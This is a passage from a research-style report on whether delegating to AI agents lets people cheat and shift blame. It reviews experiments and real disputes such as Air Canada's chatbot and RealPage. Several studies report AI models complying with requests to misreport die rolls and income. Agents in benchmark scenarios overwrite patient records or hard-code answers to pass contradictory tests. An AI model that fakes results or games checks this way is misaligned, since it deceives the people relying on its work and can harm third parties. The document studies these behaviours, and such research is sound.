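In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) compared principals who split money with a recipient themselves, over repeated rounds, with principals who hired agents to do the splitting. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A principal could get this result by continuing to hire an agent who shared little, without ever telling the agent to do so.

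A machine might not give the same relief. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had two humans, or a human and a machine, jointly make the dictator's decision in a dictator game. Whether the partner was a human or a machine made no difference to how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant difference to what they chose. However, participants shared the decision with the machine rather than delegating it, as a deployer does.

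### Rules, examples and a dial

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on delegation, with more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the results. Most of the experiments used a die-roll task in which participants saw ten rolls of a die, reported them, and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone in the first two studies saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

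In Study 1, with 597 participants, one group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

- With explicit rules, they wrote down what the program should report for each face of the die. To cheat, they had to enter a false number next to the true one.
- With training data, they picked one of three sets of example reports. One set was honest, one was sometimes inflated, and one always reported a six.
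- With a dial, they chose one of seven settings between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

Study 2, with 801 participants, had the same groups, except that people who had a program available could also choose to report the rolls themselves. Honesty rates were almost the same in both studies. The Study 2 rates below cover only the people who chose to use the program, except in the group that had no program.

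| How participants reported | Honest, both studies | Chose the program in Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% | not available |
| Program with explicit rules | about 75% | 104 of 195 |
| Program with training data | about 50% | 103 of 201 |
| Program with a dial | about 15% | 99 of 200 |

The dial increased cheating a great deal, but the 85% who moved it away from full accuracy probably include people who thought a setting between the two extremes was reasonable. Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they chose the extreme accuracy setting, so the other six settings all counted as cheating. If people had turned the dial at random, 14% would have been counted as honest, which is close to the actual result. Participants weren't choosing at random, though. Between a third and a half of them cheated as much as they could, according to the Max Planck Institute,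 while random choice would have put only one in seven at that end. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of the three categories.

### Whether deniability explains it

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability. They think people turn down profitable lies partly because they don't want to seem like liars to themselves or others. Someone who writes a rule to report every roll of one as a six has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can want the extra money and leave the false reports to the program. If they are right, honesty should fall as the instructions get vaguer, and it did. Köbis said in the institute's announcement that people are more willing to cheat through machines "especially when they don't have to say it outright".

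Other results fit this explanation less well. The fall from 95% to 75% with explicit rules surprised the researchers, and deniability can't easily explain it, because those participants had spelled out the lie. Perhaps filling in one dishonest table is less unpleasant than telling up to ten separate lies. The researchers also found no clear pattern when they asked participants about guilt, responsibility and other feelings, although deniability ought to relieve guilt.

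The more important complication is that about half of the participants in Study 2 delegated, whichever method was available. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate with the dial or the training data, since these offered better cover. People used cover when they had it, but they showed no sign of looking for it. In two later studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated.

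Study 2 therefore gives little reason to think that ordinary people often choose a machine because it will be easy to blame. It fits better with the case of a firm that already uses an AI agent for ordinary reasons and finds it easy to ask for results without asking how the agent gets them. But participants could gain no more than 25 cents by lying. A sales director who could make up for a bad year would have much more reason to look for something to blame.

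The participants also had nobody to deceive. The rolls appeared on a screen, the software recorded what people did, and no one accused them of anything afterwards. Deniability could only ease their own conscience or improve what they imagined the researchers would think of them. Northgate's director needs a denial that holds up against a rival's lawyers, and that depends on how observers judge people who delegate, which other experiments have tested. An excuse that no investigator would believe could still make a deployer feel better about a request.

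### Asking a machine and asking a person

People usually instruct today's AI agents in writing, as they would a colleague, so researchers can compare the two directly. In Study 3, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a human agent and once for an AI model. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked the machine for more cheating than the human. Raters who didn't know which agent an instruction was meant for saw no difference either.

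However, human raters thought that 40% of the instructions asked for cheating. The extra 15 percentage points may include both hints that the writers wouldn't admit to and honest instructions that the raters misread. The study can't distinguish between the two, and an investigator reading a deployer's prompts would have the same difficulty.

Study 4 used a tax task instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. The 695 people in the analysis wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average, and a human to declare 85.0%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and again the raters couldn't see it in the instructions. People who have to put a request into words seem to ask a machine for about the same thing as they would ask a person. The large effects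 came from the training data and the dial, which let people avoid stating their request in words.

Humans and machines differed much more in how they responded to the instructions. In the die-roll study, 975 people acted as agents and could earn a bonus for reporting what the instruction writer wanted. When the instructions asked for full cheating, the human agents complied 42% of the time and the AI model GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In the tax study, the figures were 26% and 61%. The gap remained when humans received instructions written for machines and machines received instructions written for humans.

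In the tax study, when asked to declare no income, 35% of the human agents declared all of it, and so did the machine in 35% of its reports. But another 39% of the humans complied only partly, declaring some of the income, compared with 4% of the machine's reports.

Each of these reluctant people is a potential witness against a deployer with something to hide. Suppose a principal asks one person after another until somebody complies fully, and each person decides independently. At a compliance rate of 42%, the principal will ask 2.4 people on average, and 1.4 of them will hear the request without fully complying. At 26%, the principal will ask 3.8 people on average, and 2.8 of them won't fully comply. A machine that complies 93% of the time usually needs only one request, and nobody else has to hear it, though the prompt may remain in a log.

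Köbis and colleagues tested three other models on the die-roll requests. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their compliance rates are out of date and don't establish how often a current model would refuse.

The researchers also tried to stop the cheating with short warnings. The mildest said that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, and the strictest forbade any misreporting of die rolls. They put each warning either in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. Any of the warnings made GPT-4 mostly honest. The other three models still cheated in most cases unless the strictest warning came at the end of the user's request. In the tax study, milder warnings in that position also worked for every model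 except Llama.

A ban on cheating does little against a deliberate deployer, because someone who wants a model to cheat won't add one. A firm that runs its own agent generally writes the system prompt too, so apart from any filters the developer runs, the model's training is the main thing that could make it refuse.

### Targets instead of orders

The researchers had written the program behind the dial to inflate the reports. A deployer who sets an AI agent a target and says nothing about method gets wrongdoing only if the agent comes up with it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do this, using 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety rule.

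In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. Its standing instructions require it to follow privacy law and ethical guidelines, and to recruit only patients who meet the medical criteria. It must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day, or the trial may be cancelled. But only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The other 25 have a lab result of 10.5, just over the limit of 10.0, and the agent can edit their records. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, had no evidence that these results were wrong, but decided they were probably data-entry errors and overwrote all 25.

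Li and colleagues wrote two versions of every scenario. In one, the user says that the agent must ensure the result. In the other, the user only mentions what meeting the target would bring, for example that a pass from a checking script indicates a good chance of acceptance. In a later revision that covers models from 2026, the share of runs in which a model broke the rules ranged from 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20), and nine of the 12 models broke them in at least a quarter of runs.

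A deployer would lose little by choosing the softer wording. Across 473 comparable pairs of runs, agents broke the rules 159 times (34%) when the user demanded the result and 139 times (29%) when the user only mentioned the target. In 30 pairs, they broke the rules only under the softer wording. Li and colleagues think this happens partly because an outright demand, unlike a hint, can trigger a model's training to refuse.

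The standing instructions would also make it much easier for a deployer to hide its intent. After an incident like the one in the clinical trial, it could publish everything it had told the agent, including the instruction to obey the law. The evidence against the deployer would be that it set a target nobody could meet honestly, let the agent edit the records and barely checked the results, but a careless deployer with no bad intentions might have done all of that too.

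Li and colleagues designed their scenarios to tempt the agents, though, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real use. AI models judged the runs, and no humans checked those judgments. Behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. Agents preparing a journal submission manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs, compared with 4.5% for agents doing nearly the same analysis for a grant renewal. A deployer couldn't rely on a hint to work, but could test it in private first.

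Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found even more cheating in newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave agents programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. For example, the test might expect 1900 to be a leap year, which it wasn't. They told each agent that its previous three attempts had failed and that the task would be accepted only if every test passed. A program that followed the specification couldn't pass every test, so the agent had to either report the problem or cheat, usually by writing the wrong answer into the code for that one case.

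The agents worked in teams with a scripted teammate. When the teammate said nothing, 62.9% of agents cheated. When it announced that it had cheated and that everyone does, the figure rose only to 66.2%. When it said that it had left the test failing and explained why, 55.7% cheated. A deployer who planted a bad example would therefore have increased cheating only slightly, because most of it happened without one.

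The choice of model made far more difference. Ozer and colleagues took their tasks from an earlier experiment, reported in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), in which cheating ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Telling agents that they had failed repeatedly was the only kind of pressure that increased cheating. A note saying that an auditor would review the agent's changes had only a weak effect.

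In both sets of tests, the agents mostly faked results. This is very different from attacking a competitor, and the victim is often the deployer, who gets a program that doesn't work or a trial full of unsuitable patients. If Northgate's director demanded a third of the rival's sales, falsifying the sales report might be easier for the agent than reserving the rival's seats. A vague target suits a deployer who would be happy with faked results, such as a firm that has to satisfy a regulator. It is less reliable for harming a particular victim in a particular way, unless the deployer also arranges the agent's access so that the harm is the easiest way to meet the target.

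A deployer can also get what it wants by choosing an agent that already tends to cheat. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let principals pick an agent after seeing how each candidate had reported past die rolls. Principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A firm that tries several AI models on its own tasks and keeps the one with the best numbers could be doing the same thing, knowingly or not. The test results it saw before choosing might show this, though its instructions to the agent would not.

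## Experiments on observers: does blaming the machine reduce blame?

Blaming the agent helps Northgate only if the rival, its customers or a court punish Northgate less than they would if it had openly ordered the attack. Researchers have tested this by letting observers take money from whoever they think deserves punishment, or by asking them how much blame each party bears.

### People and dice as go-betweens

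In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to measure how far delegation protects the person who delegates. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to himself and a second player and leave the other two with 1 each. He could also let the second player choose, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the other two players could then spend 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

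First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost 1.31 and the second player lost 3.96. Delegating cut the first player's punishment by 69%. It also earned first players the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When victims could punish, 56% of first players delegated, compared with 17% when they couldn't. In a ten-round version, victims didn't become harsher towards delegators with experience.

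The first player got less protection in another version, where he could delegate only to a computerised die that everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40% of the time. When it did, victims took 2.98 points from him, 36% less than the 4.64 they took when he chose the unfair split himself. Delegating still earned him the most, but it beat the fair choice by only 0.25 points instead of 1.13. An AI agent resembles the die in one important way, because nobody can take money from either.

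Bartling and Fischbacher propose a simple measure of responsibility that helps to explain the difference. Let p₀ be the chance of the bad outcome before the first player acts, and p₁ the chance after he has delegated. If the bad outcome then happens, and delegating had made it more likely, his share of the responsibility is

(p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

The rest of the responsibility belongs to the player who made the final choice. The measure assigns none to chance, so someone who delegates to a die and makes the bad outcome more likely is fully responsible for it. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions, but victims were more lenient towards people who used the die than it implies.

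Suppose an attack on the rival had almost no chance of happening before Northgate launched its agent, and an 18% chance afterwards. If observers see the agent as another player, the measure assigns 18% of the responsibility to Northgate and 82% to the agent. If they see it as a random device, like a die, the measure assigns all of the responsibility to Northgate. The distinction hardly matters if Northgate ran the agent twenty times, making the attack 98% likely, but observers would have to know about the twenty runs.

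The second player in the Zurich experiment could have chosen a fair outcome, but someone following an order has less choice. Oexl and Grossman (2013) tested intermediaries who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Observers still punished selfish dictators less for acting through these intermediaries, and they punished the intermediary more than when the dictator acted directly. The intermediary received no such extra punishment when they could only start a random draw. A human intermediary can therefore protect someone who has left no fair option open, and a sales director who orders the attack is in a similar position. This doesn't show that software would also protect the director.

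### When a machine makes the mistake

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared human and machine delegates. Each of the 149 participants at a German university solved ten picture puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's payment. For some the delegate was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm with the same error rate as the people in the room. The person whose payment was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, depending on whether the decision-maker had delegated and on the outcome.

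After a bad outcome, people who had used their own work received an average bonus of €0.85, while people who had delegated to the machine received €1.30, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). Delegating to a human raised the bonus only from €0.73 to €0.83, which could easily be chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to machines may help people evade punishment in a way that delegating to humans doesn't.

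This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the study tested the human and machine groups separately. The bonus improved by about 44 cents with a machine delegate and about 10 cents with a human one, but the claim requires a test of whether those two improvements differ. A rough calculation from the published averages and p-values gives about a one in five chance of a gap at least that large even if both kinds of delegate gave equal protection. The "punishment" was also a smaller bonus on average. Delegators gained nothing from a wrong answer, so nobody wanted the bad outcome.

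The participants didn't seem to expect any leniency. About 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to the human, but the difference wasn't significant. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. This fits the finding by Köbis and colleagues that people use cover when they have it but don't seem to look for it.

### Whether blame on the machine takes blame off people

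Observers can blame a machine without blaming anyone else less. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this with stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas. In the first study, 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated on a seven-point scale how much the AI seemed to have a mind, for instance whether it could plan or feel emotions. Each extra point of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company.

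Those ratings only show a correlation, so Joo's second study, with 163 people, varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants read about an AI called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog. Others read about a program without this description. This time participants rated each party separately, with no fixed total of blame to divide. Those who read about Tay blamed the AI 0.66 points more on a seven-point scale, but they didn't blame the company or anyone else significantly less.

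The third study, with 101 people, returned to asking participants to divide 100% of the responsibility, and the company's share fell again when the AI seemed human. The effect was small (about a third of a standard deviation), and it passed the usual significance threshold only because Joo used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. When shares must add up to 100%, participants can give more to the AI only by giving less to someone else. Outside an experiment, people can blame Northgate's agent more without blaming Northgate less. Even in the studies that required a fixed total, participants held the company more responsible than the AI.

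Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, found no reduction in blame for a public official either. Their respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation or prison, and the judge had agreed or disagreed. Respondents rated each party's blame on a ten-point scale.

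In two US samples totaling 2,765 people, respondents blamed the judge more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by about 9% of the scale. They also blamed the judge about 6% more for overruling it. Respondents blamed the algorithm too when it had recommended probation, but this didn't reduce the judge's blame. In a third sample of 1,423 people, blame didn't change significantly in either case. Those who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment tended to assign more blame. Northgate's customers may feel less strongly that a ticket seller should set every price itself.

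Two studies with less public detail reached different results. *When Humans Collaborate with AI* (Gill, Mahmood and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence, in four experiments on medical triage, tax filing and student grading, that people could shift blame for a bad outcome onto the AI. But observers blamed people more for overriding the AI than for following it, so using an AI may give people a new way to be blamed.

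By contrast, *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), from the digital economy research group MIT IDE, summarises experiments in which AI input did reduce responsibility. Participants read about decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare that looked racially biased. They held the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI had been involved, and advice from a human had about the same effect. The summary gives no sample or effect sizes. If the result is sound, AI involvement may have reduced responsibility because it offered an innocent explanation for what otherwise looked like prejudice. That would make the MIT scenarios the closer comparison for Northgate, whose director has a bad motive to explain away, unlike the judge who released the drunk driver.

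Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, also studied people who had done something wrong for their own benefit. Observers punished selfish decision-makers less when those people had been advised to be selfish than when they had received no advice, and more when they had ignored advice to be generous. Punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a human, though observers thought people who had followed an AI were more responsible than those who had followed a human. On this evidence, Northgate's director might be punished less if the agent were shown to have suggested the fake reservations, but a suggestion from an employee would have reduced the punishment just as much.

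### The employee next to the machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) is named after an effect that seems to contradict the autonomy defence. It reports four studies in which 1,801 participants judged a story about a bank employee who processes loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal audit then finds that the team discriminated against applicants, falsified their financial details, lent them more than they could repay or merely misfiled their applications. The story doesn't indicate which of the two was at fault. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide the responsibility.

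In every study, participants assigned the employee between 7 and about 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was a human. They did so even when they imagined being the employee. In the first study, they gave themselves 47.8 points with an AI partner and 40.8 with a human one. The severity of the harm made no significant difference.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI at work as constrained by its instructions and its role, and so see the human as the one who was free to act differently. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, it accounted for a little under half of the effect. How much of a mind the partner seemed to have did not explain the effect.

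The sliders let participants assign responsibility only to the employee and the partner, not to the bank for buying the system or setting the lending targets. The result therefore looks more like a moral crumple zone than a failed autonomy defence. If the public blamed Northgate's junior analyst, the sales director would still have escaped blame.

Nyilasy and colleagues also suggest that their effect might reverse if people heard that the AI had broad delegated authority, or that the human had to follow a fixed procedure. A deployer who blames an AI's autonomy is telling the public something like this. Wording alone might also increase blame on the machine. *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), a summary of research at the University of Essex by Rael Dawtry and colleagues, reports that people saw even simple factory machines as more capable of agency,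 and blamed them more, when the researchers called them "autonomous robots" instead of "machines". But Joo's second study showed that people can blame the machine more without blaming its owner less.

Some managers seem to doubt that an AI can take the blame for them. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2024), in *Managerial advice-taking*, asked 143 managers in German-speaking countries to forecast sales of walking aids. A marketing expert or an AI gave each manager a bad forecast, which the manager could adjust. Managers whose forecasts missed by more than 10% would have to justify themselves in writing, but some learned that they wouldn't have to if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged.

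Managers took this offer when the adviser was a human expert. They adjusted the forecast by 2.8% on average if they could hide behind the expert and by 5.1% if they couldn't, so they accepted a worse forecast in return for protection from blame. With the AI, the adjustments were 6.0% and 5.2%, so managers didn't use the protection even though the rule gave them just as much of it. Managers who found the AI socially easier to deal with behaved more as managers did with the human expert. The groups were small, with 33 managers in the one that could hide behind the AI, and the overall difference between human and AI advisers was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The experiment also doesn't show whether the managers' bosses would have accepted the excuse, because it measured only what managers did to avoid blame.

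### What could reconcile the results

The main experiments asked about different people and different kinds of harm:

| Study | Person or body judged | Harm | Observer was the victim | Change in blame or punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher, die version | Player who delegated | Unfair split, at a known 40% risk | Yes | 36% lower than for choosing it directly |
| Feier and colleagues | Player who delegated to a machine | Honest error | Yes | Bonus €0.44 higher than after own error |
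| Joo | Company | Discrimination, censorship, violent videos | No | Lower with a more human-like AI, if shares had to total 100% |
| Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy | Judge who took advice | Mistaken release | No | Unchanged or slightly higher than for deciding alone |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Employee working with an AI | Lending violations and filing errors | No | 7 to 14 points higher than with a human colleague |

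The human's role probably explains most of the conflict between these results. The judge and the bank employee were close to the decision, and observers could easily imagine them stopping it. The company in Joo's stories was further away, and the player who delegated in Zurich had given up the final choice. A machine's involvement might therefore reduce blame for a distant executive but increase it for an employee working beside the machine. None of these studies varied only that distance, so this is a guess.

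The results on human-likeness are less consistent. Joo found that people blame an AI more if it seems to have a mind, while Nyilasy and colleagues found that a partner's apparent mind didn't explain how people divided responsibility. But participants in the Nyilasy study compared an AI with a human colleague, while Joo's compared a plain AI with one described as having a dog and a favourite film. Perhaps a name and a personality make an AI easier to blame, but people still expect an employee to supervise it.

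Observers were lenient even in the two experiments where they had lost money themselves, although victims might be expected to reject excuses more readily than bystanders do. But they had lost only a few euros or Swiss francs. A rival that has lost a holiday weekend's sales has much more reason to find someone who can pay.

Intention is the hardest factor to assess, because most of the machine experiments described accidents or left the human's motives unclear. Leib and colleagues did study selfish choices, and the decision-makers in the MIT scenarios seemed biased. In both, advice from a machine reduced blame about as much as advice from a human. But the decision-makers in these studies had taken advice, and none had secretly ordered a machine to do harm.

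### Weapons and false claims

Survey experiments on weapons have mostly measured public support for them. In three experiments on a representative US sample, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied a system's autonomy and asked how much respondents blamed the drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. This design can help show whether autonomy protects an operator from blame after an accident. It doesn't cover a government that intended the deaths and reported them as a mistake, and the operator isn't the official who would make that claim.

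Researchers also know little about how people abroad would respond. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026), a cross-national survey experiment, notes that earlier experiments relied almost entirely on US respondents and often used terrorist targets, which may have raised approval. A foreign government would judge a malfunction claim differently from a survey respondent, because it may have its own intelligence about the attack and may have reasons, such as avoiding a war, to accept an excuse it doesn't believe.

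None of the studies described here directly tests a false claim of malfunction. The researchers told observers what the machine had done, or that nobody knew who was at fault, and the observers had no reason to suspect a lie. A direct test would show people the same harm with and without a deployer's statement that its AI had acted alone, and measure how many believed the statement. It would then tell some of them that the deployer had ordered the harm, and measure how much more they punished a deployer who had lied than one who had admitted the order at once. If lying adds to the punishment, estimates based only on the harm understate the risk of using the excuse.

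How a deployer makes the claim could also matter. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce an unfair division of money. Recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily when the spokesperson announced it, because of how the spokespeople delivered the news. Northgate's press officer could therefore increase the blame even with a plausible story.

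Most of the evidence about AI also consists of stated blame, which has no consequences for respondents and may not affect what they do. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy found that the small changes in blame they measured had no effect on whether people would vote for the judge. Respondents also knew only the few sentences they were given. A judge or investigator can ask for the director's messages and the agent's permissions, and can question the people who set up the agent. Northgate's customers, though, would probably know little more than a survey respondent, because they would see only a headline and a statement from the company.

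## Cases: companies and public bodies that blamed an algorithm

Most of the best-documented real disputes involve simpler software than Northgate's agent, such as a chatbot, a scoring formula or a forecasting tool. These tools had much less freedom than the agent to choose their own methods, which should make them harder to blame.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of their ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the lower fare within a week, and was still seeking a refund in February.

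An Air Canada representative then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". But when Moffatt brought a small claim, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline never explained why, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the argument a remarkable submission. He found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

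The claim that Air Canada's chatbot was a separate legal entity, often attributed to the airline, was Rivers's description of what its argument implied. The argument he recorded would have applied equally to human staff, so it didn't depend on the chatbot's autonomy. The airline also filed a boilerplate denial of every allegation and relied on contract terms it didn't supply. This looks more like an airline trying every available argument in a dispute over C$880 than a plan to blame the chatbot.

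The Air Canada case best fits the careless launch, one of Northgate's four histories. Nobody suggested that Air Canada wanted to mislead bereaved customers. The excuse was opportunistic, since the airline made it only after a customer had complained and a representative had admitted the error. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it used, so the tribunal never learned why the chatbot gave the wrong answer.

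### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine chose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. It chose only seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who did much of the front-line work. It also chose some senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

Residents protested on 18 December at an event meant to celebrate the first vaccinations. Leaders blamed what they called a very complex algorithm. One of them, Tim Morrison, told the crowd that it "clearly didn't work" (BigDATAwire, *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu*, 2020).

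The algorithm was a formula that people had written. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it ranked staff by risk of infection, age and the part of the hospital where they worked. Residents had no assigned location and were mostly young, so they ranked low. Karen Hao, who covered the formula for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* that it was not that complex. Anyone who checked the finished list for residents could have seen that they ranked low.

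Someone at Stanford may have knowingly left the error in place. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), the residents wrote that, as they understood it, leaders had learned of the error on Tuesday and decided not to fix it before Friday's release. Stanford apologised. Within a week it had a new method that gave more weight to exposure to the virus at work, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020).

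This too looks like a careless launch, at least until the Tuesday. If the residents were right about the date, leaders knew for three days what the formula would do and did not change it, so from then on the result was their decision and not a failure of the formula. But the residents were reporting what they had heard, and no court examined their claim.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, its tool for planning care after a hospital stay. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of the US public health scheme for older people. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say they paid premiums for a promised review of their claims and got nH Predict instead. Killoran and Park report that the plaintiffs also allege UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and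 counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing.

The plaintiffs took the 90% figure from the share of appeals that patients won, so it may not apply to denials that patients didn't appeal. If fewer than 1% of patients appealed and 90% of those won, the appeals are evidence of error in fewer than 1% of all denials. Patients who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases, or they may have been too ill to try.

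UnitedHealth has since given details of its claim that humans made every decision. Its subsidiary naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. Only its roughly 122 doctors can deny care, and they don't rely on nH Predict, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The tool estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. Coordinators use it to help decide when to check whether the patient still needs to be there.

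Both sides could therefore be partly right. If the tool predicts a 14-day stay and the coordinator schedules a review for day 14, a doctor may decide to deny further care, but the tool influences how soon that review happens. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the schedule.

In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the AI tool's goals, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, the savings the company expected, and how it rewarded staff (*Order*, 2026). The judge refused the plaintiffs the source code and data. If UnitedHealth did want more denials, a savings forecast would probably be better evidence of that than the code. But the public may never see the evidence, since ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial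 Lawsuit* notes that these documents will stay private.

The judge also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth brought in the contractor and the tool together, so the increase doesn't show how much each contributed. The increase could also mean that UnitedHealth had previously paid for care that patients didn't need.

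The case is at an early stage. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denied nearly every allegation and noted that the court had not certified a class. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to apply for class status and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. The court has since given the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked for new dates for other steps, so the trial may come later. If the plaintiffs prove what they allege, the case will resemble Northgate's open target, because the company will have wanted savings and known how the tool produced them. According to UnitedHealth, there was neither misuse nor malfunction.

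### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued the company, and they later added six property managers as defendants. They mainly allege that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on leases, renewals and occupancy, which the software used to recommend prices to competing landlords (US Department of Justice, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2025). Landlords could coordinate this way without speaking to each other because each had its own agreement with RealPage.

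The department also alleges that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align their prices, and that they had a saying about a rising tide lifting all ships. RealPage denies wrongdoing. It says that the plaintiffs misunderstand the product and that landlords use it for fewer than 10% of US rental units (Fortune, 2025). North Carolina's attorney general alleges that landlords used the software to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV. Both figures could be accurate, but the local one matters more to renters, who have to choose among apartments near where they live and work.

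The Justice Department says RealPage's pricing software had "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. If that is right, people wrote the upward pressure into the software, which would make it harder for a landlord to claim that the software acted alone. A pricing program could in principle learn by itself that high rents are profitable, without anyone telling it to collude, but RealPage hasn't claimed that this happened.

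In 2026, a judge approved the department's settlement with RealPage, which required neither damages nor an admission of wrongdoing. RealPage may no longer use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. It must also let landlords reject its prices, and any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases.

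In a separate lawsuit by renters, a court gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359.9 million, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* by Hausfeld, a law firm representing the renters. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court didn't decide who was right. The states' lawsuit continues after a court refused to dismiss it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in a similar suit by the District of Columbia.

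If the allegations are true, this is also an open target, because landlords asked for higher rents and left the coordination to the software. But landlords may have joined the same program for different reasons. One may have joined because its competitors had, and another because it thought it was buying better forecasts.

### Staff who work beside a chatbot

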